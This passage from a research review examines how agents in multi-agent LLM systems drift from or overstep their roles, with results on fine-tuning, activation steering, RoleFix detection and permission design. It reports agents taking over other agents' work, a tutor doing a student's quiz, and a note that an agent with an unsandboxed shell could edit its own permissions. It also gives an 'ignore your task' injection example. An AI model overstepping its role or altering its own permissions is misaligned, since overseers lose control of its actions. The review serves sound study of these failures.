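| Game villain: respect the player's safety signals | 58.0% | 62.4% | 3.8% |
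| Game villain: stay in character | 4.0% | 19.7% | 73.0% |

In one conversation, the tutor did the student's work while still sounding like a tutor. It offered to "walk through" two examples from the student's quiz, then factored the expression and cancelled the common term itself.

*RoleFUZZER* suggests that a model trained to be helpful will break a rule that conflicts with what the user wants. The villain results suggest that other trained habits matter too. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually respected the player's safety signals but often dropped the character, which the paper links to the model's safety training. Although the confidentiality rule also requires tutors to withhold something, they rarely broke it, perhaps because they are trained to protect privacy as well.

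This explanation is still a hypothesis. The study didn't compare a model before and after training for helpfulness, so it can't rule out that Qwen is worse at following instructions than the other two models.

The rates also overstate what ordinary users would see, because the planner searches for violations and spends about half of its conversations on variations of scenarios that have already caused them. When Qwen was the tutor, 64% of the variations on scenarios with a clear breach led to another one. The same pressure therefore produces the same failure fairly reliably, but an average student might apply much less of it.

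In a team, the pressure would come from another agent's message or from the task itself. A model asked for a program tends to write one, which would explain why ChatDev's reviewer often oversteps. That explanation fits less well with ChatDev's tester and MetaGPT's architect, which also aren't supposed to write the program but rarely overstepped. The conflict with helpfulness plausibly causes some oversteps, but nobody has shown how many.

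### Long conversations

As a conversation grows, the role instruction becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li et al. (not the CAMEL group) that found significant drift within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the experiment had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself. Li et al. suggest that models pay less attention to their original instructions as other text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites Robinette et al. (2026), who found that several kinds of model follow instructions less well as conversations get longer.

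Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a less gradual change in real work. For *ContextEcho*, they collected 57 long sessions, most of them programming, from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. They copied one session of 9,643 agent steps at 12 points. In each copy, they asked a model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. They did this with 23 models and compared the answers with those the same models gave after meaningless filler text of equal length.

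A model might say it had no preferences after the filler but choose Python after the real session. Answers were scored from 0 to 3 on how much they sounded like the model's usual assistant manner, and 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and then stayed about the same. Length alone can't explain it, because the filler was just as long.

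Ding and colleagues measured the model's manner, though, and a coding agent can say it likes Python without taking on another agent's work. When models continued the same coding task, the real session even made their tool calls more accurate, probably because it contained useful information about the task.

*Drift No More?* (2025) also questions the idea that drift keeps growing. It measured how far a model's answers drifted from those of a reference model that kept to the goal, in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations. The paper argues that the gap tends to settle at a stable level, and that a builder can lower this level by intervening.

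Many breaches happen too early in a conversation for its length to be the cause. In *RoleFUZZER*, Qwen clearly broke the rule under test in its first reply in 22% of the conversations where it played a tutor. By the seventh reply, it had done so in 48%. Zhou et al. report that oversteps in ChatDev occur mainly in the opening discussion between the chief executive and the chief product officer, but that discussion can last ten turns, long enough for the kind of drift that Li et al. found.

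The most dramatic figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). Rath projects that drift cuts the share of tasks a multi-agent system completes from 87.3% to 50.6%, and that it becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. He modelled the agents on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models instead of running real agents, and the simulation's settings determined which answers were correct. The figures therefore follow from his assumptions and aren't evidence of how real agents behave.

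The paper's abstract and results describe projections, but its limitations section refers to data from financial services and to observation periods of up to 18 months, which makes the paper easy to misread. Yang and colleagues cite it among studies showing that agents leave their roles in practice.

One part of Rath's method, a measure of how well a task's type predicts which agent handled it, could still be useful with real logs. In the lighthouse pipeline, the measure would fall if the planner began making clips as well as shot lists. Rath gives no separate result for it, even from the simulation.

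There is good evidence that models follow instructions less well in long conversations, but only weak evidence that this explains why agents take over each other's work.

### Agents that are stuck

An agent that can't finish its own part may look for another way to complete the task, as the lighthouse planner does when the generator keeps failing. The evidence for this is a few incidents. Magentic-One's agents tried to reset a password after failing to log in, and the ChatDev reviewer wrote code after receiving a program with no main function. These cases don't show what the same agents would have done if nothing had gone wrong.

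The test suggested earlier for the lighthouse planner could settle this if the generator worked in half the runs and failed in the other half. A second version could leave out information the planner needs, such as the length of the film, to see whether the planner asks for it or makes a decision that belongs to someone else.

### Smaller models

Yang and colleagues tested the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 in the same system, which makes the comparison fairly clean. The larger model overstepped less often, but only by about seven percentage points.

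Models of about the same size can differ greatly in how often they leave their roles. In the tutor role, Qwen3-32B gave away full answers about three times as often as Gemma 4 31B. Training presumably accounts for most of that gap. A builder choosing a model for a narrow role would learn more from testing it in that role than from its size.

### Fine-tuning on conversations that stayed in role

Zhou and colleagues tried to train ChatDev's chief executive and chief product officer agents to stay in their roles. They ran ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on training tasks from SWE-Dev and kept only the conversations that ended with a correctly formatted closing marker, which they took as a sign that neither agent had overstepped. They then used these conversations as training examples for each role.

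They then fine-tuned the models with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $\phi_0$, the new matrix is

$$\phi = \phi_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. If $\phi_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, for example, it contains a million numbers. At the size that Zhou and colleagues chose, $B$ and $A$ would contain 32,000 between them.

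The training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{role}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{role}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{ii}.$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, falls as the model becomes more likely to write the text of the selected conversations. The second part falls as each agent's messages come to resemble its own role description more than the other agents' descriptions. It uses the shares behind the role clarity score, where $p_{ii}$ is the share of agent $i$'s similarity that goes to its own description. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts.

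In the earlier example of the two executives, the chief executive's own share was 0.881 and the product officer's was 0.622. This gives a role term of about 0.30, mostly from the product officer.

Zhou and colleagues trained each agent alone and both together, with and without the role term. The table shows the share of 500 SWE-Dev test tasks in which an agent overstepped its role.

| Agents fine-tuned | Qwen, with role term | Qwen, without | Llama, with role term | Llama, without |
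|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.4% | 46.4% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Chief executive | 40.6% | 41.0% | 0.65% | 0.9% |
| Chief product officer | 18.0% | 23.0% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| Both | 8.4% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

With Qwen, training the product officer accounted for most of the reduction in oversteps, while with Llama, training the chief executive alone almost eliminated them. The two agents had the same jobs with both models, so which agent is a team's weak point depends on the model as well as the role.

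The role term adds little to the reduction. When both agents were trained, it changed the result by 11 tasks out of 500 with Qwen, which could easily be chance, and by one task in the wrong direction with Llama.

The clarity score rose sharply only when training included the term. For Qwen, it rose from 0.53 to 0.91 with the term and fell to 0.52 without it. But the term trains the model on the same shares that the score measures. The fine-tuned model also turns its own messages into the vectors used for the score, so training could raise the score by changing the model's internal numbers while barely changing what the agents write. Scoring the messages with an unmodified model would show how much of the rise comes from the text.

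A similar problem affects the overstepping rate. Zhou and colleagues chose training conversations that ended with the closing marker, then used the same marker to measure success. A model trained on these conversations should learn to write the marker even if it still does the other agent's work.

Yang and colleagues repeated this kind of fine-tuning and had GPT-4o judge the results. In ChatDev with Qwen, the share of tasks in which a model overstepped its role fell from 42.7% to 11.5%, so the training seems to change more than the marker. In MetaGPT with Llama, the share fell only from 25.3% to 19.3%.

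Program quality improved less than overstepping fell. On the SRDD tasks, the overstepping rate Zhou and colleagues measured fell from 81.3% to 15.5% with Qwen and from 62.3% to zero with Llama. The average quality score rose by 1.4 percentage points with Qwen and by 5.9 with Llama, and slightly fewer of Qwen's programs ran than before. Either the oversteps did little harm to the programs, or the marker counted many conversations that contained no harmful overstep. Zhou and colleagues don't report quality for training without the role term, so the term's effect on the programs is unknown.

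### Steering a model while it writes

Yang and colleagues adjust the model's internal state as it writes, without changing its weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called an activation. Their method, dynamic role activation steering, changes the activation at one layer and needs two things prepared in advance for each role.

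The first is a role vector. Yang and colleagues give the model a subtask $x_n$ twice, with and without the role's instruction, and record the activation at the last piece of text each time. The role vector is the average difference over $N$ subtasks:

$$\mathbf{v}_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_n^{\text{with}} - \mathbf{h}_n^{\text{without}}\right).$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each subtask and leaves the shift that the instruction causes. Adding the resulting vector to an activation should therefore act like a stronger instruction.

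The second is a detector that estimates from an activation $\mathbf{h}$ how likely it is that the agent is overstepping:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_r^\top \mathbf{h} + b_r).$$

The detector multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and an offset $b_r$, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$. Yang and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of trajectories that kept to the role and ones that overstepped it.

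Each time the model is about to write the next piece of text, the software computes $p$ and updates the activation:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,p\,\mathbf{v}_r.$$

The constant $\alpha$, which was 1.2 for Qwen, sets the overall strength. If the detector gives a probability of 0.05, the software adds 0.06 times the role vector. At 0.9, it adds 1.08 times the vector, slightly more than the full effect of the instruction.

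In the ChatDev review of the cultural-facts program, the detector's estimate began to rise before the reviewer wrote any code, which gives the software time to act before the reviewer oversteps its role. Steering produced the second version of that review, in which the reviewer only gives advice.

Yang and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. The table shows their results for ChatDev with Qwen on the 1,200 SRDD tasks.

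| Method | Overstepping trajectories | Quality score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 987 | 0.755 | 341 s |
| One good and one bad example in the prompt | 389 | 0.813 | 294 s |
| GPT-4o checks each reply and requests a new one if needed | 257 | 0.811 | 461 s |
| Fine-tuning | 196 | 0.830 | 228 s |
| Constant steering | 93 | 0.821 | 207 s |
| Steering scaled by the detector | 132 | 0.838 | 211 s |

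In both systems and with both models, steering scaled by the detector raised quality by 10.0% to 11.1% relative to the original system, or about 7 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Tasks finished at least 1.5 times as fast, and the agents read and wrote roughly 25% to 40% less text.

Preparing Qwen for each role took 16.4 GB of memory at peak with steering, compared with 45.3 GB with fine-tuning. Steering also needed about a ninth of the computation. Neither comparison includes the work of finding suitable trajectories, which for steering meant running 2,000 tasks and labelling the results to get enough examples of overstepping.

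Constant steering adds the same amount of the role vector at every step, regardless of the detector's output. It resulted in the fewest oversteps, but it sometimes produced meaningless text in trajectories where the agent was already keeping to its role, and its quality was lower than that of scaled steering. Turning steering on only when the probability passed 0.5 also did slightly worse than scaled steering, with 151 oversteps and a quality score of 0.822.

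The table shows that adding two examples to the prompt achieved about 70% of the quality gain from scaled steering, without training or access to the model's internals. But it left nearly three times as many oversteps, so the choice depends on how much damage a single overstep can do.

The success of steering suggests that many oversteps happen when the role instruction has too little influence on what the model writes next. It doesn't show what weakened that influence, though conversation length and the model's tendency to give a helpful answer are both possible causes. Yang and colleagues also didn't report a test with a random vector or another role's vector, which would show whether the direction matters or whether any similar disturbance makes an agent write less.

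### Where these methods apply

Both methods require access to a model's internals. A company that rents a model through an online service usually sees only the text, so it can't read or adjust the activations. It may be able to fine-tune the model if the provider allows it, but probably not with Zhou and colleagues' role term, which also requires access to the internals.

The builder also has to know the roles in advance, because each one needs its own training or its own vector and detector. Yang and colleagues applied their method only to the few roles that overstepped often. They prepared it on one set of software tasks and tested it on another, which is some evidence that it carries over to new tasks, but the agents had the same jobs in both sets. If an orchestrator creates a new role for each task, there would be no training, vector or detector prepared for that role.

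All the results for teams come from 7B and 8B open models building small programs. Larger models may overstep less, leaving less room for improvement, or they may overstep in ways that a detector trained on small models' mistakes would miss.

Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge the results. They checked its judgements by hand only for ChatDev with Qwen, so the reductions for Llama and MetaGPT depend on GPT-4o being equally accurate in those cases. Its judgements covered only work that belongs to another role.

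Even under that definition, steered agents overstepped at least once in nearly 8% of tasks in both systems where Yang and colleagues counted oversteps. That rate may be acceptable for a reviewer whose worst mistake is pasting code into a comment, but it would be high for an agent that can delete another team's files.

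## What coordination failures follow when roles break down?

When an agent oversteps its role, it usually affects other agents too, because they build on what they receive from it. This can lead to duplicated work, conflicting changes and a misleading record. But these failures also happen in teams where every agent keeps to its role, so finding one doesn't prove that an agent overstepped.

### How one overstep spreads

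Suppose a programmer agent has written a program for booking meeting rooms, and a reviewer agent has been told only to comment on it. The reviewer notices that bookings have a start time but no end time. It says so in its comments, but it also rewrites the booking function to take an end time and saves the new version in the shared folder. The programmer reads the comments and adds a length in minutes to its own file. A tester then writes tests for the reviewer's version, while another agent writes a manual for the programmer's. Both files run and both came from another agent on the team, so neither the tester nor the manual writer has an obvious reason to distrust the version it found.

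Two agents have now done the same job, and their changes conflict because one version takes an end time and the other a number of minutes. The shared record is also misleading, because the tester reports that all the tests pass, which is true only of the reviewer's file. Readers would assume the report covers the program in the manual.

The team has also lost an independent check, because nobody except the reviewer has examined the reviewer's code. If a booking later fails, it's unclear who should fix it. The programmer is responsible for the code but didn't write this version, and the reviewer wrote it but has no duty to maintain it.

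How far the problem spreads depends on the system. ChatDev passes only the agreed solution to the next phase, so one version would normally remain, though perhaps without a proper review. In a shared folder, both versions can remain until the end. ChatDev tasks with an overstep ran longer, but the running times don't show what took the extra time. Experiments on coordination in general provide better evidence about the individual steps.

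### Coding agents that overwrite each other's work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, each agent had to add one feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and couldn't see each other's changes, but they could send messages at any time. Software then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. For comparison, a single agent had to add both features.

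GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone but only 183 as a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone but only 168 as a pair. The paper gives the average loss as 30% in one place and 41%, adjusted for difficulty, in another, so the counts are a clearer guide. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

One failure closely resembles the booking example. An agent renamed a function so that it could edit several files at once, and told its partner. The partner replied that it would continue from the version it could see, which still edited only one file. The merged program failed because the new code passed a list of files to the old code, which expected a single name.

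In another task, one agent had to add a pattern that recognises a kind of identifier. It warned its partner not to add the same pattern, but the partner said it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's version, which was incorrect. The benchmark lets agents agree to divide the two features differently, but the first agent had objected, so this looks like a takeover.

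A merge without reported conflicts can still lose work. In one case, one agent added functions for registering filters, and the other rewrote a class in the same part of the file. The software reported no conflict, but the merged file lacked the first agent's functions. The second agent had predicted that the changes would combine cleanly, so both the messages and the merge report were misleading about the state of the program.

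Letting agents message each other reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't significantly improve their success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do. The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to an agent acting as if its partner's announced work didn't exist, 32% to broken promises and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. So even if a reviewer announces its rewrite, the programmer might still work on the old version.

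### Failures when every agent keeps to its role

Most of the failures in *CooperBench* can happen without any agent exceeding its role. In one task, two agents each added a feature without exchanging any messages. In the merged program, one file used another that hadn't finished loading, and the program crashed. Neither agent had touched the other's feature, but they had failed to share information that both needed, like the navigator described earlier that never passed its solution to the planner.

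An agent can also mislead the rest of the team by doing its own job badly. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that compared the cost of an annual pass with that of ordinary tickets. The agent responsible for ticket prices supplied wrong figures. The budgeting agent used them correctly and concluded that the pass cost more, when it cost less. The error spread as the reviewer's rewrite did, but every agent was doing its assigned work.

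One can tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking whether the problem would have occurred if the agent had kept to its role. Without the reviewer's rewrite, there would have been only one booking program. The ticket agent, however, could have kept to its role and still found the wrong prices. Some failures have both causes. In the booking example, the reviewer overstepped by rewriting the code and then failed to tell the programmer. A clear message might have prevented the duplicate, but someone else would still have needed to review the reviewer's version.

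### How team structure affects the spread of errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four ways of organising a team. It gives each structure an error amplification factor, with the single agent set at 1.0.

| Structure | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose results are combined at the end | 17.2 |
| Decentralised team, whose agents communicate with each other | 7.8 |
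| Centralised team, with an orchestrator | 4.4 |
| Hybrid of the centralised and decentralised structures | 5.1 |

The teams and the single agent used the same total amount of reasoning text, so the teams had no extra text to use for checking. Even the best team structure had a much higher factor than the single agent. But the experiment varied how the agents were connected, not whether they kept to their roles, so the factors describe errors in general.

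*CooperBench* also suggests that larger teams coordinate less well. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop may be due to more work rather than worse coordination, if each extra agent brought another feature.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why a central agent could help. It assumes that $n$ agents each do one part of a task, that each makes an error with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. A central agent catches a share $d$ of the errors. The whole task fails if any error gets through, which happens with probability

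$$P_{\text{fail}} = 1 - \big(1 - p(1-d)\big)^n.$$

If four agents each have a 10% chance of error and their work goes unchecked, the task fails 34% of the time. A central agent that catches three quarters of the errors reduces the failure rate to 10%.

In the same model, failure can become more likely when the checker takes over some of the work. Suppose the central agent does one of the four parts itself, is as likely to make an error as the agent it replaced, and misses all its own errors. It still checks the other three parts. The chance of failure then rises from 10% to 17%. The increase would be smaller if the central agent could catch some of its own errors.

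*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* defines error amplification as the team's chance of failure divided by a single agent's. It cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 as measurements that its theory should explain, but the two papers probably don't measure the same thing. The factor can't exceed the number of agents under this definition, so 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* warns that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. The formula explains how a central check could help, but it doesn't account for the measured factors.

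### Finding where a failure began

When a booking program fails its final test, the original mistake may have come from an earlier agent rather than the last one to work on it. Finding that mistake means working backwards through the agents' trajectories. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) helps a language model do this by giving it a map of which types of error tend to lead to which others.

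They build the map from runs in which the errors have already been labelled. For two types of error, $A$ and $B$, they first calculate how often $A$ comes before $B$ in runs that contain both, ignoring ties. This is $\mathrm{Prec}(A,B)$. They then calculate how much more common $B$ is in runs that contain $A$:

$$\Delta_{PR}(A,B) = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A).$$

The strength of the link combines the two:

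$$w(A,B) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Prec}(A,B)\cdot \Delta_{PR}(A,B)}.$$

For example, in 100 hypothetical runs of the booking team, a reviewer rewrites code in 40. The programmer works from an outdated version in 20 of those 40 runs, either before or after the rewrite, and in 6 of the other 60. The difference between the two rates is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. If the rewrite came first in 18 of the 20 runs with both errors, $\mathrm{Prec}$ is 0.9 and the link has a strength of 0.6.

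A strong link between two errors doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a difficult task might cause both. Hou and colleagues therefore test some links by having a language model repair the first error, then regenerating the agent's later reasoning to see whether the second error disappears. They leave the results of all tool calls unchanged, so the test could miss errors that spread through a shared folder. In the booking example, the programmer reads files through a tool and would receive the same files even after the repair.

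To diagnose a new run, a language model reads the trajectory with the map and lists the errors. If the map suggests that these errors often lead to others not on the list, a second call checks for them. The table shows the results, scored out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on TRAIL, a collection of agent runs with human-labelled errors.

| What the model had to find | General tasks, alone | General tasks, with EDGE | Software tasks, alone | Software tasks, with EDGE |
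|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | 33.5 | 42.1 | 26.7 | 39.0 |
| Step where it began | 35.7 | 30.2 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Both together | 13.7 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The map helped Gemini recognise types of error, but Gemini rarely identified both the type and the step correctly. EDGE also doesn't identify the responsible agent. A builder could look up which agent acted at the step EDGE identifies, but on long software tasks that step would usually be wrong.

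Hou and colleagues built the map partly from the runs used in this test. When they set some TRAIL runs aside and built the map from the rest, the score for types of error still rose by 8.4 points for one model and 2.4 for another, so the benefit doesn't come only from reusing the same data.

On the MAST collection, EDGE usually found more of the errors but also raised more false alarms, and accuracy fell for seven of eight models. Always answering that an error was absent would have been right 69.5% of the time, more often than any of the models. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because that method would find no errors, but the comparison shows how many false alarms a builder would have to check.

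### Producing role errors on purpose

Kong and colleagues instead try to identify the agent responsible for a failure. Few labelled failures are available to learn from, so their system, Aegis, creates them. It starts with runs in which a team solved its task, then uses a language model to interfere with one or more agents, either by changing what an agent reads before it acts or by replacing its response afterwards. Aegis keeps a run only if the team now fails. The correct label for each run is already known because Aegis chose the agent and the type of error.

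Aegis creates a role error by prompting the interfering model to make an agent take decisions and actions beyond its authority. For example, an agent that writes code might start criticising other agents' work, which is the critic's job. Withholding information is a separate type of error. The collection has 9,533 failed runs containing 24,843 deliberate errors, of which 1,824 are role errors.

These numbers don't measure how often agents overstep without interference. The collection also leaves out harmless oversteps, because it includes only failed runs. Each run contains an average of 2.6 deliberate errors, so some of those labelled as causes may not have contributed to the failure.

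Training on the collection greatly improved how well a model identified faulty agents in other runs made by Aegis. The best model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 35.8 to 76.5 on a score that penalises both faulty agents missed and agents wrongly blamed. On Who&When, a separate collection of failures that nobody caused deliberately, its score rose only from 49.9 to 51.1. Scores for identifying both the right agent and the right type of error were much lower, at 16.6 on Aegis's own test and 4.0 on Who&When.

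The small improvement on Who&When suggests that the model partly learned to recognise the style of the artificial errors. Kong and colleagues found more evidence of this when they trained the model for longer. After two passes through the data, it kept improving on Aegis's test but got worse on Who&When.

The ticket-price case shows that a model can identify the agent at fault but misdiagnose its error. Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed the failure to an agent that checked the work later. The model trained on Aegis correctly identified the pricing agent, but described its error as stopping before the final checks rather than supplying the wrong prices. A developer who relied on that diagnosis might add another check without fixing the source of the wrong prices.

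### Catching a role error during the task

A team could avoid much of this investigation by correcting an overstep before other agents use the result. The preprint *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (2026) proposes a system for this called RoleFix. It is based on 500 logs from a team with a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, all running on GPT-4. Two people labelled each turn, and their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

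The preprint sorts what it calls role drift into four types, but only one necessarily involves an overstep.

| Type | Example from the preprint | Does it require an overstep? |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | A reviewer changes the source code | Yes |
| Redundant work | A planner and a coder write similar design documents | No, the builder may have assigned design to both |
| Conflicting decisions | A planner chooses Python and the coder uses Java | No, the builder may not have said who chooses |
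| Futile debate | Requests for clarification continue for more than five turns | No |

Of the turns with drift, 12.3% belonged to more than one type. The preprint formally defines drift as an agent producing output outside the set of actions its role allows. This definition fits boundary violations but not the other three types. For example, two agents can write the same document while each stays within its permitted actions, so comparing each output with its agent's role wouldn't reveal the duplicate.

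RoleFix requires every agent to begin each turn by stating its role, what it will produce and what it needs from others. In the booking example, the reviewer might promise a list of faults and ask for the programmer's latest file. If it promised an updated program instead, the overstep would be clear immediately. The reviewer could also promise a list of faults and then write the program anyway, so RoleFix checks the output as well.

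The detector first uses simple rules to check that the declaration is complete, look for words that don't fit the role, and compare what the agents need from each other. If the result is unclear, as it was in 23% of turns, a language model judges whether the output fits the role. The combined detector scored 0.85 out of 1 on labelled examples, compared with 0.64 for the rules alone and 0.77 for the language model alone.

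When RoleFix detects drift, it sends the agent feedback on the error and prompts it for a new answer. If the agent keeps drifting, the orchestrator gives the work to a more suitable agent, and the team resumes from the state saved after the last turn without drift. In the booking example, this would discard the reviewer's program before the tester could find it.

The preprint gives two different rules for when work is reassigned. In the text, work is reassigned when an agent drifts again on the same subtask within three consecutive turns. In the published algorithm, it is reassigned on an agent's third recorded drift, even if the earlier ones were long ago or on other subtasks. The algorithm also accepts the agent's new answer without checking it again, so a second overstep could reach the rest of the team.

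RoleFix was tested on 100 software tasks and 50 research tasks, again with GPT-4.

| Measure | Without RoleFix | With RoleFix |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52.3% | 76.1% |
| Turns with drift, per task | 18.7 | 6.1 |
| Subtasks that had to be redone | 34.2% | 11.8% |

RoleFix added 8.3% to response times but cut the total time per task by 32.4%, because the agents had less work to redo. The declarations alone reduced drift by 33.7%, detection reduced the remaining drift by 28.2%, and repair reduced what was left by 31.5%. The preprint reports all three reductions as relative to the original system, but they match the overall fall of 67.4% only if each is relative to the previous step. On that reading, the average number of turns with drift fell from 18.7 to 12.4, then to 8.9 and then to 6.1.

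These are large improvements for a method that doesn't change the model, but it's unclear how much of the benefit came from preventing oversteps. The drift count includes long debates and duplicated work, and the preprint doesn't report how many boundary violations RoleFix prevented. Repair also gives agents another attempt at work that went wrong, which could raise the completion rate even if their roles didn't cause the problem. A fairer comparison would give the original team the same number of extra attempts without mentioning roles.

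## How do system designs hold components to their roles?

RoleFix corrects an overstep after an agent has made it. A builder can also design the system so that the agent can't overstep, or so that the overstep has little effect. The methods range from role instructions, which rely entirely on the model's cooperation, to permissions, which work even if the model doesn't cooperate. Even a strict limit on file access doesn't stop an agent from sending a harmful message, so most systems need several methods.

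### Role instructions

Instructions can forbid takeover, unassigned direction and permission breaches, but can't reliably prevent any of them. Fine-tuning or steering can make a model follow its instructions more often, but enforcement still depends on the model's compliance.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon for running teams of agents. According to the paper, agents in conversation frameworks such as MetaGPT have only the authority their prompts give them. That is slightly too strong for MetaGPT, which gives its product manager and engineer different tools, but it fits ChatDev's reviewer and programmer well.

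Builders still need to give components instructions, because software can't easily express some limits. For example, a file permission can't distinguish a comment that suggests a correction from one that contains a whole new program.

### A fixed order of work

Software can decide which component acts next and where each output goes. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system that works this way. A Composer drafts a text from source documents, a Corroborator checks the draft against those sources, and a Critic judges how well the draft makes its case. A draft with unsupported claims goes back to the Composer before the Critic sees it. A draft that the Critic scores below a threshold, usually 85, also goes back. The Composer can't skip a check by saying the text is finished.

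*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also takes the final decision away from the models. The system checks whether another agent has completed its task. Six language-model roles identify what that agent claimed, decide what to check and gather evidence. Ordinary software runs the roles in order and computes the verdict by a fixed rule. If the evidence conclusively refutes a required condition, the verdict is "refuted". A check that crashes never counts as a pass. No role can set the verdict itself, but a role that misjudges the evidence can still cause a wrong one.

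Fixed message routes limit an agent's ability to direct agents it wasn't assigned to direct. By default, an L3M agent can message only the agents above and below it in the tree of agents. Two agents with the same parent can't message each other unless someone grants them permission. The software fills in the sender's name, so an agent can't pose as its parent.

A fixed order prevents an agent from taking over decisions about what happens next, and the lack of a route to another agent prevents it from sending that agent instructions directly. Neither controls what an agent does during its own turn. MetaGPT's product manager, for example, often overstepped its role even though the agents work in a fixed order. An agent can also still breach its permissions or leave instructions in a shared file.

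### Required output formats

Each role in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* returns a set of named fields instead of conversing, and the software rejects anything that doesn't fit the format. A role gets one retry after a formatting error before its work counts as failed. The role that reviews evidence, for example, reports whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the check was carried out faithfully, and why. The format has no field for a replacement check, but the reviewer could describe one in the explanation, which is free text.

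A narrower format leaves less room for this. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts bug reports from web pages anyone can edit. A page could contain an instruction such as "ignore your task", so the sorting agent never reads the page itself. Instead, a small program passes the page to a temporary agent with no access to project files or the network, and asks it whether the page reports a particular kind of fault. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the sorting agent.

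A choice among $N$ possible replies carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so the page can influence the sorting agent by at most

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.6 \text{ bits}$$

each time, provided that nothing else about the call, such as its timing, carries information. The answer can still be wrong, and the sorting agent would have no way to tell.

Structured formats can also expose omissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight. In free text, the assistant leaves out the departure airport, and the booking agent wrongly assumes the traveller is leaving from head office. With a form, the booking agent sees the empty field and asks for the airport.

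A strict reply format prevents an agent from handing over another agent's work or giving instructions in its reply. It doesn't prevent permission breaches, because it doesn't control which tools the agent uses before replying. It can also exclude useful information. If the lighthouse critic could return only a score, it couldn't report that the tower bends.

### Restricted tools and least privilege

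Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its job requires. Eisenach and colleagues trace the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The simplest way to apply it is to leave out tools a role doesn't need, as Sun and colleagues do in their role contracts.

| Role | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | List the claims in the other agent's work | Read and search files |
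| Compiler | Turn each claim into conditions to check | Read and search files |
| Critic | Look for missing or excessive conditions | Read and search files |
| Oracle | Propose ways to check each condition | Read and search files, use the web |
| Executor | Run the check and save the evidence | Read, write and search files, run commands |
| Judger | Review the evidence | Read and search files, run commands |

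Whether these contracts are enforced or only stated in a prompt depends on the software that runs them. With Anthropic's Claude SDK, a toolkit for building agents, each role receives only the tools on its list, so an extractor that tried to run a command would have no tool for it. With OpenAI's Codex command-line program, the limits exist only in the prompt, so an extractor that tried the same thing would only be disobeying an instruction.

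Sun and colleagues used Codex for their experiments, so their results don't show how well the enforced contracts work. The roles that handle evidence did run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network access. Sun and colleagues list mechanically enforced role permissions as future work.

Even the enforced version leaves a gap, because a general tool such as command execution gives an agent many permissions at once. The judger needs to run commands to audit evidence, but it could also run a new check itself and take over the executor's job. It has no tool for writing files, but a command can usually write them too.

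L3M normally hides tools that an agent lacks permission to use, instead of showing them and refusing the agent's requests. But a builder can also give an agent an unsandboxed shell, a tool for running commands. The agent could then edit the file that records its own permissions, and only a review of the command could stop it. New agents don't get this shell by default. L3M's agents completed fewer benchmark tasks when they had no shell of any kind.

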